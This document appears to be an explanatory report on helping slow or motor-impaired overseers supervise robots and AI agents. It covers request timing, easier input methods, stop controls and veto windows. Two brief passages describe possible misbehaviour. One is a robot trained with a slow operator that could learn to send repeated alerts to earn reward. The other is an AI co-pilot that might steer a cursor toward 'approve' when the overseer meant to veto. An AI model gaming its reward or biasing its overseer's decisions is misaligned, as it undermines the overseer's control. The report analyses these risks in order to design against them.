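ThriftyDAgger also changes what triggers a request. The robot asks for help when a situation is unlike those it has learned from, or when it estimates that it is unlikely to finish the task. The supervisor sets a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the software derives the thresholds from it. In three of the four conditions in a user study, ten people looked after three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game that required concentration. In the fourth, HG-DAgger, they watched the robots constantly, decided for themselves when to take over, and did not play the game.

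| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Card pairs found | Robot tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant watching | 10.6 | 198 | – | 5.1 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 9.2 |

LazyDAgger more than halved the number of takeovers compared with SafeDAgger, but people found only about three more pairs in the game. ThriftyDAgger had only two fewer takeovers than LazyDAgger, yet people found twelve more pairs. Much of this is explained by how long people spent controlling the robots. Each session lasted 350 time steps, which left about 116 steps for the game with SafeDAgger, 130 with LazyDAgger and 171 with ThriftyDAgger. The number of takeovers probably mattered less because the game and the robots were on a computer in front of the participants. It would have mattered much more if they had needed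 to walk to the robot or take off gloves.

### Developments since 2025

Many robot-learning systems still depend on someone who watches all the time. In the physical set-up for *Q-OIL*, a supervisor monitors the robot throughout training, takes over with a hand-operated controller when it gets stuck, and resets the objects after each attempt. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, operators also monitor the robots and take over when necessary. The paper excludes the human's actions around each handover from the training data because people hesitate or make abrupt adjustments then. Switching control can therefore reduce the quality of an intervention as well as delay it.

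*HELP* (2026) shortens the time it takes to switch between robots. Two people supervise twelve robots. One stays on the floor to watch and reset the robots, while the other takes over remotely through a virtual-reality headset. When the floor operator or a predictive model picks out a robot that needs help, the system sends its camera feed to the remote operator, who no longer has to walk from robot to robot.

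The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that ThriftyDAgger is only as good as its estimates of novelty and risk. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* argues that a fixed uncertainty threshold becomes unsuitable as a robot's skills change.

Software agents can also ask early and keep working. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person who is available only some of the time. After an agent submits a question, it can continue with steps that do not depend on the answer, or search existing records for it. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. A delayed reply does not hold the agent up until it runs out of other work, so an agent with ten minutes of such work left loses no time if the reply takes ten minutes. If the person types slowly, however, the system should at least save what they have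 written before withdrawing a half-answered question.

### A robot that learns when to ask

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) combines the timing of requests with a choice of which ones to send. The robot explores tunnels and rough ground, where it sometimes gets stuck or goes over the same area again. A remote operator can help by placing a waypoint on the map for it to drive to.

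The robot's software predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and with help. It learns both predictions from records of earlier missions, by comparing how much new ground the robot covered with and without an intervention. A third part of the same network decides whether to send an alert, taking later consequences into account. The training data came from 134 simulated missions and from simulated interventions modelled on those of 27 real operators. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), which studied those operators, found that novices step in early and often misplace waypoints, while experts wait until the robot meets an obstacle and then guide it away from trouble.

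Jiang and colleagues compared the learned policy with three simpler ones in simulation:

- The threshold rule sends an alert when the robot has moved less than 4 cm in over 12 seconds, or has explored nothing new for 10 seconds.
- The score rule uses the two predictions but does not plan ahead. It asks when expected progress alone is below 0.2 and the expected usefulness of help is above 0.2, both on a scale from 0 to 1.
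- LinUCB, which the researchers adapted from work on robot-assisted feeding, estimates the immediate reward of asking and of not asking, and adds a bonus for uncertainty.

With simulated novices, the robot explored 190 square metres under the threshold rule, about 205 under both the score rule and LinUCB, and 217 under the learned policy. Dividing these areas by the reported progress per alert gives roughly 40 alerts for the threshold rule, 19 for the score rule, 16 for LinUCB and 13 for the learned policy. Most of the reduction in alerts therefore came from predicting whether help would be useful, and a smaller part came from planning ahead.

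#### The user study

Twenty people, most of them novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area. Each did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one with no alerts, one with threshold alerts and one with learned alerts. Throughout, they also had to accept or reject the labels on photographs of objects the robot had detected.

| Average per session | No alerts | Threshold alerts | Learned alerts |
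|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time (s) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy did significantly better than both alternatives on area explored and workload, but recovery time did not differ reliably. The learned policy mostly removed alerts that would not have led to progress. Based on the averages, about eight threshold alerts per session led to progress and nine did not, compared with nearly seven and four for the learned policy.

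Workload was highest when the robot made no requests. Adding threshold alerts lowered the workload score by 7.8 points, and replacing them with fewer, better alerts lowered it by another 4.3. Participants said the alerts saved them from watching the robot while they checked photographs. Requests can therefore make supervision easier for a busy overseer, so it is not best to make as few as possible.

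People trusted the robot slightly more with threshold alerts, though the differences were well within what chance could produce. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people trusted these alerts more because a simple rule matches visible signs of failure, such as a robot that has stopped. This explanation is plausible, and an overseer who can't see why a request has arrived may need longer to understand it.

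#### Slow answers

The simulated operators responded to every alert immediately, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real people may delay or ignore alerts. In the user study, the robot took 11 to 14 seconds on average to start moving again after an alert, including the time people took to respond. If an operator needs 30 seconds to place a waypoint, the robot may have freed itself by then or moved to where the waypoint no longer helps. To get help in time, the robot would have to request it before getting stuck, when the need for help is less certain.

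The reward used in training also leaves out the operator's effort. An alert that leads to an intervention and progress earns between 6 and 11 points, depending on how much new ground the robot covers. The reward is the same whether the operator took two seconds or two minutes to place the waypoint. If nobody responds, an alert earns a point when the robot stays stuck, so a robot trained with a slow operator could learn to send repeated alerts while the operator is still responding. Subtracting an effort penalty for each alert, as in the ask-or-act rule, would discourage both time-consuming requests and repeated alerts.

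### When movement is the main cost

None of these studies reports including anyone with a motor impairment. Their results should carry over best where the main burden of a request is lost attention. If a request comes at the end of a sentence, the patient with ALS does not have to remember what he was writing. But if he needs 13 seconds to read a request and select an answer, a request timed this way will still take him 13 seconds.

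The patient's breaks are also further apart. At about four words per minute, he takes nearly two and a half minutes to type a ten-word sentence. For one of the two Microsoft employees, a maximum wait of little more than a minute would have been enough to keep every urgent alert from arriving at a busy time. If requests to the patient waited at most one minute, about six in ten of those that arrived during his sentence would still interrupt it. A program trained on ordinary typists could also mistake the four-second gaps between his key presses for breaks.

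What counts as a free moment may also differ. An office worker is free when they stop using the computer. By then, someone who needs a carer's help to set up their equipment may have disconnected it, and would have to repeat the whole set-up to give a single answer. For that person, the best time for a request is during a break in writing, while the equipment is still running.

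## Trials with people who have motor impairments: fewer questions and cheaper answers

A well-timed request can still take 13 seconds to read and answer. Designers can reduce the effort further by having the system ask fewer questions or by making each answer easier to give. Researchers have tried both with people who have motor impairments, though often with only one or two participants.

### A feeding robot that estimates its user's workload

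Some people who cannot lift a fork eat with the help of a robot arm, which has to skewer each bite before bringing it to the mouth. The right technique depends on the food, since a carrot needs force and a soft slice of banana needs a tilted fork. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, built a robot that either picks one of six techniques itself or asks the person which to use. It decides whether to ask by comparing its uncertainty with a learned estimate of how much the question would burden the person.

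To learn that estimate, the researchers ran an online study in which people answered questions from a simulated robot. Fourteen participants had mobility limitations from medical conditions such as spinal cord injury, cerebral palsy and spinal muscular atrophy. Three were occupational therapists who restricted the movement of one arm to simulate the effects of a stroke, and 89 had no limitations. Every one or two minutes, the robot asked them to pick the name of a food from a list, draw a box around the food, or explain in their own words why the robot had failed to pick it up. In some versions of the study, they also added numbers or transcribed a video. After each answer, they rated their workload on a modified NASA-TLX.

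The researchers combined three of the ratings into a score from 0 to 1, with 40% of the weight on mental demand, 40% on effort and 20% on time pressure. The people with limitations and the therapists averaged 0.40, and the people without limitations averaged 0.36. This difference is statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was nearly 0.3. Some of it may come from the wording, because the first group rated how "mentally or physically demanding" a question was, while the second rated only mental demand.

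A linear model then predicts the workload *W* at time *t*, counted in steps of ten seconds:

*W*(*t*) = γ*W*(0) + Σ *w*ᵢ · *q*(*t* − *i*) + *w*₀.

Here *W*(0) is the person's workload at the start, and *q*(*t* − *i*) describes any question that came *i* steps ago: how hard it was, what kind of answer it needed and what else the person was doing. The weights γ, *w*ᵢ and *w*₀ come from the ratings.

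The robot also keeps an estimate of how often each technique works on the food in front of it. Suppose its best technique seems to work 60% of the time and the next best 50%, and either estimate could be off by 20 points. The second technique could then be as good as 70% and the first as bad as 40%, which leaves a gap *G* of 0.3. The robot asks when

*G* > *sW*,

where *W* is the workload it predicts if it asks now and *s* is a scaling factor that the researchers tune beforehand. This is a version of the ask-or-act rule, with *G* in place of the expected gain from asking and *sW* in place of the intervention cost. It's only an approximation, because *G* can be wide even when both techniques would work equally well and the answer would make no difference.

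### Fewer questions, more failed attempts

Banerjee and colleagues first tested the rule in a simulation based on recorded attempts to pick up food. The simulated robot had up to ten attempts per item. If it asked, it repeated the recommended technique until it succeeded, so it never asked about the same item twice. They ran the rule with three workload models, one fitted to people without limitations, one to people with limitations (including the therapists), and one to everyone together.

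| When the robot asks | Items asked about | Success per attempt | Attempts per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| By the rule, model from people with limitations | 33% | 0.34 | 3.1 |
| By the rule, model from everyone | 67% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| By the rule, model from people without limitations | 87% | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| Always | 100% | 0.73 | 1.5 |

Banerjee and colleagues take the drop from 87% to 33% as a sign that the robot adapts to people who find questions more burdensome. But the robot's attempts also succeed only half as often for those people, and it does little better than a robot that never asks. The simulated robot eventually picked up every item in both cases, so nobody would go without food. But people who find questions more burdensome would wait longer for it, and soft food may not survive several failed attempts.

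Over a twenty-bite meal, the person with limitations would answer about 7 questions instead of 17 but wait through 63 attempts instead of 33, or nearly three more attempts for each question avoided. If an attempt takes 15 seconds, each avoided question adds about 41 seconds of waiting, so avoiding a question saves time only for someone who needs longer than that to answer it.

The rule gives this result partly because it counts every question as workload but doesn't count failed attempts. Watching a fork miss the same slice of banana three times is also tiring, and the workload score excludes the frustration rating. As with the fixed-loss threshold earlier, the system rarely asks questions when its rule leaves out the time a slow overseer loses to errors.

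The fitted models also exaggerate the difference between the groups, whose average ratings were 0.04 apart. In the simulation, always asking led to a higher workload than never asking, by 0.23 for people without limitations and by 1.0, the entire scale, for people with limitations. The model for people with limitations was fitted to only 705 answers, compared with 4,272 for the other group, and Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions between questions are not always intuitive. They also used these models to score the results, so the simulation can't show whether the questions would really be so burdensome.

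The rule did no better for people with limitations than always asking or never asking, even on the researchers' own combined score, which gave success 70% of the weight and workload 30%. The rule scored 0.34, always asking 0.36 and never asking 0.35. When success had 80% of the weight, the robot asked about 80% of items rather than 33%, so it matters a great deal who sets the weight. Interviews with disabled users address that question. The figures are also rough, since each is an average of three runs that differed widely.

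### The trial with real food

Banerjee and colleagues then tested a real robot arm with 19 people. Eighteen had no mobility limitations, and one was a 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis. The robot had up to three attempts each at banana, carrot and cantaloupe. People answered its questions by voice and had no other task.

| Average per plate | Never asks | Asks by the rule | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
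| Questions | 0 | 1.74 | 3 |
| Foods picked up, out of 3 | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| Success per attempt | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Change in workload score | −0.02 | +0.21 | +0.39 |

Selective asking did much better here. Under the rule, the robot asked an average of 1.74 questions per plate, which gained about half a food. Always asking added 1.26 questions per plate but gained only another 0.15 of a food, so the questions asked under the rule were about two and a half times as useful as the extra ones. Without help, the robot usually managed the carrot and cantaloupe within two attempts but struggled with the banana. In most trials, the rule made it ask about the banana and handle the other two alone.

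The participant with multiple sclerosis rated demand, time pressure and effort low whether or not the robot asked questions, but rated the robot as more successful when it asked selectively than when it never asked. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the answers were easy to give by voice and that this person was used to asking for help in daily life. Asking fewer questions would have saved this participant very little effort. Someone who answers by switch might feel differently, but the study included no such person.

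The trial therefore supports leaving out questions whose answers would not help much, as the exploring robot in the previous section did, but it doesn't support asking people fewer questions because they have a disability.

### Shorter answers and the time it takes to read them

The other remedy is to make answers easier. The simplest way is to ask yes-or-no questions, which help people with the slowest input most. In *Auditory Electrooculogram-based Communication System for ALS Patients*, four people with ALS could answer one question every nine seconds, but their calculated spelling speed, assuming no errors, was about one character per minute. At that rate, four yes-or-no answers can identify one of sixteen options in 36 seconds, less time than they would need to spell one letter. An agent should therefore ask them "Is the date wrong?" rather than "What should I change?" It should also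 let them reject every option, or they may have to accept a wrong one.

When an answer does need words, software can predict them from a few letters. In the phrase system that Cai and colleagues tested with two men with ALS, typing the initials "ishpitb" can bring up "I saw him play in the bedroom". If the right phrase is missing, the user can spell out one or more of the words. If only one word is wrong, he can select it and pick a replacement. In the worst case, he can still write what he wants by spelling out every word.

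The man in the laboratory became 61% faster in scripted conversations, which would cut the time for a ten-word correction from 2 minutes 28 seconds to 1 minute 32. He was 46% faster in unscripted conversations, but there were too few of these to rule out chance. The second man had averaged 8.1 words per minute in everyday use over six months. With the new system he reached 10.4, or 29% faster, based on 27 phrases he wrote on six days.

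The improvement depends on how often the model guesses the intended phrase. The man in the laboratory needed to type only the initials for 78% of his scripted turns and 67% of his unscripted ones. In simulations, the model found about two thirds of phrases from the initials when it had the preceding conversation, and about half as many when it did not. An AI agent asking for a correction would usually have such context, because it can identify the action the overseer is correcting. It might offer "wrong date" or "cheaper supplier" before the overseer types anything.

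#### When suggestions slow people down

In the study by Cai and colleagues, the 19 people who typed by touch saved 1.4 seconds of key presses per word but spent 1.7 seconds on the system's extra steps, mostly reading and choosing. They took about two seconds to select a phrase of one or two words and more than twice as long for a phrase of eight or more. They were 13% faster on average in scripted conversations but 10% slower when they made up their own replies, perhaps because it was hard to compose a sentence and abbreviate it at the same time.

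Simpler word prediction has the same problem. *Exploring the impact of word prediction assistive features on smartphone keyboards* found no significant gain in speed for blind users, who tended to type a few letters and then go through the list of suggestions. *Touch-Typing Detection Using Eyewear* describes earlier research by Anson and colleagues, who argued that prediction can slow people down on a physical keyboard because they have to look away from the text they are copying. When the input method already required people to look at the screen, prediction made them faster. A gaze typist is always looking at the screen, so a list of suggestions takes time to read but doesn't require a shift of attention, while a nurse who glances at a tablet during a procedure has to shift attention as well as read.

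*Text Typing Using Blink-to-Alphabet Tree for Patients with Neuro-Locomotor Disabilities* describes a recent system in which the user blinks to select a group of letters, then a smaller group, until one letter is left. A language model corrects spelling and spacing. Ten participants typed 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast with this system as with three other methods. The test messages were very short, such as "Hot" and "Change Body Position". They were close to the length of an answer to an agent, but we can't infer much from them about longer corrections.

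### Help with aiming and grasping

Software can also assist the movement itself. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a wearable system that reads brain signals without surgery. An AI "co-pilot" infers the user's target and helps move a cursor or a robot arm towards it. Special Education Today quotes the abstract of the study by Lee and colleagues, which reports that a participant with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times the previous rate with the co-pilot. The participant could also move blocks with the robot arm, which had been impossible without the co-pilot.

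A gain that large could make approvals practical for someone who could not otherwise give them reliably. But the AI's help carries a risk here that does not arise with blocks. If the AI wrongly predicts that the overseer will approve, it may pull the cursor towards "approve" when the overseer meant to veto. The prediction should therefore not draw on the agent's own assessment of the action, and the help should be equally strong towards both buttons.

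*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, from the Tokyo company Araya, that combines brain signals, muscle signals and eye tracking to let several people direct several robots in a kitchen. Users can choose from three levels of autonomy, in which they steer with some assistance, share control with the robot, or leave the whole task to it. An editorial, *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, reports that more autonomy reduced users' workload while maintaining accuracy and efficiency. At the highest level, though, users make fewer decisions, so a lower workload there does not mean that oversight is easier.

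#### A week at home with a head-worn controller

The most detailed trial took place in the home of Henry Evans, a 62-year-old man who cannot speak and has quadriplegia after a brainstem stroke. He can turn and tilt his head and move his left thumb enough to click a mouse button. Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Independence in the Home*, fitted a motion sensor to a chin strap so that he could control a mobile robot with his head. He clicked to switch between driving the robot, moving its arm, moving its wrist and an idle mode in which his head movements had no effect.

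Every day for a week, he moved a blanket off his legs, wiped his face with a tissue and threw the tissue away. The task took him 16 minutes 30 seconds on the first day and 8 minutes 44 seconds on the last. Progress was uneven, and he still needed almost 14 minutes on the sixth day.

On the fifth day, he tried three other tasks with and without Driver Assistance. With this feature on, the robot looks for objects the researchers named in advance and treats the one nearest its gripper as his target. It then helps him line up with that object by turning its base and adjusting the height of its arm. It helps less when two objects are almost equally near, because the target is less certain. He still decides when to drive forward, reach out and grip.

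| Task | Time without assistance | Time with assistance | Mental demand without (1–7) | Mental demand with (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving two cups | 7 min 34 s | 7 min 33 s | 3 | 1 |
| Fetching a drink can | 11 min 3 s | 3 min 18 s | 5 | 1 |
| Putting a towel in a basket | 8 min 47 s | 4 min 52 s | 5 | 1 |

Assistance cut the total time by 43%. He did each task only once in each condition, so practice could explain some of the difference for the towel, where the assisted attempt came second. Practice can't explain the result for the can, where he did the assisted attempt first. The can stood about ten feet away, where he found it hard to judge depth, a problem that automatic alignment could solve. Assistance saved him no time with the cups, but without it he knocked one over and a researcher had to reset the scene.

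His ratings of effort fell as much as his ratings of mental demand, while he rated physical demand only 1 or 2 even without assistance. Although he steered the robot with his head, most of the burden was evidently concentration. With assistance on, he rated his feeling of control 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps because the robot left the main movements to him.

Driver Assistance would help an overseer repair a robot's mistakes, although it wasn't designed for approvals. In the ask-or-act rule, it reduces *k*, the number of inputs a repair takes. An overseer who can put a dropped cup back in three minutes instead of eleven can let the robot act alone more often.

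### Fitting the input to the person

At first, Evans had to click two or more times to put the robot into idle mode. After two days he suggested holding the button down instead, because he often clenches his hand during a spasm, when he coughs, or when the robot does something unexpected. The researchers also removed most of the triple clicks, which he found hard to make. In the first few days, a researcher had to stop the robot twice because it came too close to Evans and he froze. Later in the week he put it into idle mode instinctively. Practice probably helped as well, but the new control let him stop the robot with a reflex that had been a nuisance.

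A control that suits one person may be useless to another. In *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots*, Ranganeni, Ponto and Cakmak (2023) had 10 people with motor impairments and 13 without operate a robot in a kitchen through a web page. Participants could make the robot move for two seconds per click, move for as long as they held the button down, or start with one click and stop with another.

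Holding the button was the most popular choice in both groups. None of the people with motor impairments chose to move the robot in two-second steps, because the repeated clicks tired them. Some people without impairments chose the steps because they worried that continuous movement might damage the robot. A designer who tested only with people without impairments could have made the steps the default. Holding the button would not have worked as a default for everyone either. One man steered with a head array, a set of sensors around the headrest, which could not press and hold, and he was unable to complete one of the tasks with the default setting.

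A diagnosis is a poor guide to the right device. Three of the participants had spinal cord injuries at the same level and were paralysed from the chest down, yet one used a trackball, one a stylus, and one both a trackpad and a trackball. People generally drove the robot faster and with fewer clicks when they chose their own settings. When picking things up, though, most people were faster on their second attempt, whichever settings they used. Practice may at first matter more than settings for a complicated task.

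Kong, Pavani and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptType*, found even larger differences in a study of typing in virtual reality. Ten people with upper-body motor impairments could choose how to enter text, point and confirm a selection. Six could not use the hand-only method at all. Nine chose voice as their main input, but they confirmed selections in many ways: tapping a finger or a whole hand on the desk or armrest, curling a wrist, or looking at a key for a set time. One participant rated voice the best method and another rated it the worst, and participants also disagreed about gaze.

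Averages can also hide how well an input method suits a particular kind of answer. Voice alone was fast for writing new sentences, at 33 words per minute, compared with less than 7 for gaze or hand alone. When people had to correct errors in an existing sentence, which is closer to correcting an agent, they gave up on or failed 15.1% of attempts by voice. They failed 2% with the combination each person had chosen, usually voice plus a way of pointing.

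Successful corrections took 24 seconds on average by voice and 34 seconds with the combination. If each failure wastes 60 seconds, the point at which the researchers advised people to move on, both methods take about 35 seconds per completed correction. The combination would still be the better choice for an overseer, because a failed correction may let a wrong action go ahead.

#### Choosing among the options

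The three people who helped design AdaptType each spent more than an hour trying out its many options and found the process overwhelming. The final version therefore has a language model suggest three set-ups, based on a questionnaire about the person's movement and speech. All ten participants chose a main input that was among their suggestions, and eight chose a suggested way to confirm.

However, the questionnaire could not replace experience. Of the six people who had time to adjust their choices after using them, three changed how they pointed or confirmed. One switched from gaze to pointing by hand because the eye tracking worked badly for her. The six averaged 36 words per minute with the adjusted version, but they always used it last, so they had had more practice by then. An AI agent could likewise suggest a few ways to answer and invite the overseer to change them after a few days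 of real requests.

### Comparing the two remedies

The trials support making answers easier over asking fewer questions. The feeding robot asked 42% fewer questions under its rule than when it always asked, but picked up slightly less food. The phrase system cut the time per word by 38% for one gaze typist and 22% for the other, and Driver Assistance cut Evans's total time by 43%. The savings are similar, but easier input did not require the system to make more decisions without the person. It also speeds up corrections, so it helps even when the system acts without asking and makes a mistake.

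It makes sense to improve the input method before deciding which questions to leave out, because an estimate of how much a question burdens someone applies only to the way they answered when the researchers measured it. If the same person later gets a faster input method, a system that still uses the old estimate will ask too little. Once the burden has been measured again, the best questions to leave out are those whose answers would rarely change what the system does.

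These results come from very few people. The results for faster or easier input come from Evans, two gaze typists and one participant with a brain–computer interface. Only one person with a motor impairment tried the feeding robot's rule with real food. The two studies of personal settings each had ten participants with impairments, but they compared ways of driving a robot and of typing, not ways of approving or vetoing an action. No trial gave the same people both fewer questions and an easier way to answer them. Evans had taken part in many earlier robot studies, and both gaze typists used their equipment every day, so a beginner might need more practice before seeing similar gains.

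## Engineering evidence and standards: stop controls for slow or effortful input

Faster typing and better aiming help an overseer approve and correct actions, but stopping a system is a different problem. Stops are rare and urgent, and the overseer may need one just when the usual input has failed. Henry Evans froze when his robot came too close, and someone who steers by gaze could lose control because the robot's arm moved between the camera and their eyes. A stop control should therefore work without the screen, sensor and software that the overseer uses for everything else.

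ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard ISO 13850, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger an emergency stop. The stop must be available at all times and override all other operations. The machine must then stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset itself must not restart the machine. This edition is current, but ISO is reviewing it.

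The standard also requires that people can decide to stop the machine without first considering the effects. This especially helps a slow overseer, because hesitation adds to a response that is already long. Someone will hesitate to stop a robot if it might drop a hot drink in their lap. They may also hesitate to stop a software agent if doing so deletes unsaved text, because typing about 120 words by gaze takes half an hour at four words per minute.

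ISO defines an emergency stop device as manually actuated, so a gaze or breath control would presumably have to supplement a physical button within a carer's reach. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires that if a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. The patient and a carer could therefore each have a stop control that works whichever position is in use.

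### Four kinds of stop control

The alternatives to a stop button are veto windows; hold-to-run, in which the machine moves only while the overseer keeps a control pressed; and automatic pauses, in which the system stops at intervals and waits for permission to continue.

| Design | Effort over time | How a stop gets missed | How a false stop happens | If the overseer falls silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
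| Press-to-stop | One input per stop | The overseer cannot reach or work the control in time | Accidental press | The system continues |
| Hold-to-run | Constant pressure | A spasm keeps the control pressed | The grip tires or slips | The system stops at once |
| Veto window | Reading each announcement, plus one input per veto | The window closes first | Accidental or mistaken veto | The action goes ahead |
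| Automatic pauses | One input per pause | The fault comes between pauses | Every pause that was not needed | The system stops at the next pause |

Hold-to-run controls deal best with a lack of input, but a ten-minute job requires ten minutes of steady pressure. They also rely on a person in trouble letting go. Evans's hand clenches in a spasm, which could have kept his robot moving when he most needed it to stop. Handheld controls for industrial robots often have a three-position switch, which stops the robot both when the operator lets go and when they squeeze hard. That would not help the man in the kitchen study whose head array could not press and hold at all.

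More frequent automatic pauses shorten the time a system can run unsupervised but require more effort from the overseer. If a robot pauses for confirmation once a minute and each confirmation takes 4 seconds, a ten-minute job needs about 40 seconds of confirmations, and the robot can run for up to a minute after the overseer loses the ability to respond. Pausing every ten seconds cuts that minute to ten seconds but raises the total confirmation time to four minutes.

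A press-to-stop control combined with an automatic pause when the input device fails would take much less effort. The Machinery Regulation already requires that a lost connection or power failure not create a hazard, and that the machine not drop what it is holding. A robot carrying a cup should therefore stop with its grip closed. Neither the control nor the automatic pause helps if the overseer falls asleep while the equipment works normally, so long tasks still need an occasional pause.

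### How fast a machine may move

A slow stop is less dangerous if the machine is slow too. If the machine can travel a distance *d* before it does harm, and the overseer needs *t* seconds to stop it, its speed *v* should satisfy

*v* ≤ *d*/*t*.

If a machine must stop within 10 cm, an overseer who can stop it in 0.5 seconds can let it move at 20 cm per second, while one who needs 4 seconds has to limit it to 2.5 cm per second. The stopping time includes noticing the problem, deciding to stop, making the input and waiting for the machine to come to rest. It should be a time the overseer can nearly always achieve, since an average would be too short for about half of all stops.

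Counting the braking time in full is slightly too cautious, because the machine slows down as it brakes. If *t* covers only the time before braking starts, and the machine then slows at a steady rate *a*, the condition is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*. At a braking rate of 0.5 m/s², the limit is 15 cm per second for a person who responds in 0.5 seconds and 2.48 cm per second for one who takes 4 seconds. Stopping instantly would raise the second limit only to 2.5 cm per second, so a slow overseer gains far more from a quicker input than from better brakes.

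Some delays come from the interface rather than the person. When an interface highlights eight options in turn for 1.5 seconds each, the overseer may wait 10.5 seconds for "stop" to light up, which limits the robot to less than 1 cm per second. If any press of the switch means "stop" while the robot is moving, the wait disappears. An overseer who can stop the robot in one second can let it move at 10 cm per second.

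A robot handing someone a cup has less room to stop as it gets closer, so its permitted speed falls. If stopping takes 4 seconds, the permitted speed at 5 cm is 1.25 cm per second, and moving from 40 cm to 5 cm at that speed takes 28 seconds. If the robot instead starts faster and slows as the permitted speed falls, the same movement takes 4 × ln(40/5), or 8.3 seconds. Under this rule, however, the robot would never touch the person, because the permitted speed falls to zero with the distance. Other measures, such as soft materials and limited force, have to make contact harmless. This fits the principle in ISO's standard that an emergency stop complements other safeguards rather than replacing them.

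The rule also gives how long a robot may keep moving after an eye tracker stops detecting the overseer's eyes. At 2.5 cm per second with 10 cm to spare, the robot can wait almost 4 seconds before stopping, long enough to ignore blinks. At 20 cm per second it has only half a second, so ordinary blinks and glances away could cause false stops.

### Veto windows

The software equivalent of distance is the number of irreversible steps an agent can complete before the overseer stops it. If stopping takes 30 seconds, an agent that sends two messages per second will send 60 in that time. If the overseer can accept at most three wrong messages, the agent should send no more than one every ten seconds. Alternatively, it can announce each irreversible step and wait before taking it, with the delay based on the slower end of that overseer's measured response times. The agent can continue reversible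 work in the meantime.

The table shows why a fixed delay does not work for everyone. Suppose an office worker typically needs 2 seconds to read an announcement and veto it, while the patient typically needs 13, the time one gaze typist took to read and choose a phrase. Suppose also that each person's response times follow a log-normal distribution, with one response in twenty taking more than 2.3 times as long as the typical one.

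| Veto window | Vetoes the office worker misses | Vetoes the patient misses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 3% | 97% |
| 15 s | Under 0.1% | 39% |
| 30 s | Under 0.1% | 5% |
| 50 s | Under 0.1% | 0.4% |

A five-second window gives the office worker reliable control and the patient almost none. A designer who tested it only with office workers would have no reason to suspect a problem. The agent would also record the patient's silence as consent.

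Web accessibility rules address this directly. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) come from W3C, the body that sets standards for the web. Under W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)*, a closing window in which a user can react to a request counts as a time limit. Websites must let users do at least one of three things:

- turn the limit off before they meet it
- adjust it beforehand to at least ten times the default
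- extend it at least ten times, after a warning that gives them at least 20 seconds to respond with a simple action.

W3C's *What's New in WCAG 2.2* confirms that version 2.2, published in October 2023, keeps this criterion essentially unchanged.

The tenfold range comes from clinical experience and other guidelines. W3C gives the example of a 15-second limit for pressing a switch, where 150 seconds would be enough for almost everyone. A five-second veto window would have to extend to 50 seconds, and the patient in the table would then miss one veto in 250. Extending the limit on request works less well for vetoes, because pressing a key to get more time takes about as much effort as pressing a key to veto. It helps an overseer who needs longer to read or decide, but not one who struggles to press the key. W3C also ranks extension last of the three options and turning the limit off first.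 With no time limit, the agent would wait until the overseer answered, so the veto would become an approval.

The criterion exempts real-time events such as auctions, limits that are essential to an activity, and limits longer than 20 hours, which is more than a full waking day. An agent that buys concert tickets might have only two minutes before the seats go back on sale. W3C recommends moving as much as possible out of that period, so the overseer could set a maximum price in advance. Based on the 20-hour exception, an agent could announce large payments a day ahead. That would also suit the nurse, who might be busy with a dressing for longer than a veto window of a minute or two. The stricter criterion in W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.3 No Timing (Level AAA)* allows time limits only for real-time events and non-interactive media such as video, which would rule out most veto windows.

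Making an action reversible avoids the problem of time limits. W3C does not count a five-second notice of new email as a time limit, because the message stays in the inbox. By the same reasoning, an "undo" button can disappear after five seconds if the overseer can still undo the action from a list the next day.

WCAG covers only web content, but the Machinery Regulation has a similar rule for machines. A machine must give a warning before it starts if the operator cannot make sure that nobody is in the danger zone and the machine cannot prevent a start while someone is there. People must then have time to leave or prevent the start. The regulation does not specify how many seconds, so a manufacturer would have to consider how quickly the people nearby can move.

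### Accidental activation

A control that responds to very small movements is easy to use but can also be triggered by accident. With gaze control, a stop button that displays the agent's status could be triggered just by reading it, a problem known as the Midas touch. The button should therefore display no information and sit where the eyes rarely rest. Stopping a robot by gaze also requires the overseer to look away from the robot to find the button, while using a thumb switch or making a sound would let them keep watching.

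Muscle signals cause similar errors. *A dexterous soft hand exoskeleton restores intentional grasping* (Nassour, Berberich and colleagues, 2026) describes a motorised glove for a man with ALS whose right hand was almost completely paralysed. The glove reads faint signals from his muscles and detected 97.1% of the grasps he intended. Its specificity at rest (how reliably it stayed still when he wanted no grasp) was 94.6%. Error-correcting software raised specificity to 99.6% and could stop a wrong grasp within half a second. The man preferred a sensitive setting, which is understandable when false grasps end so quickly.

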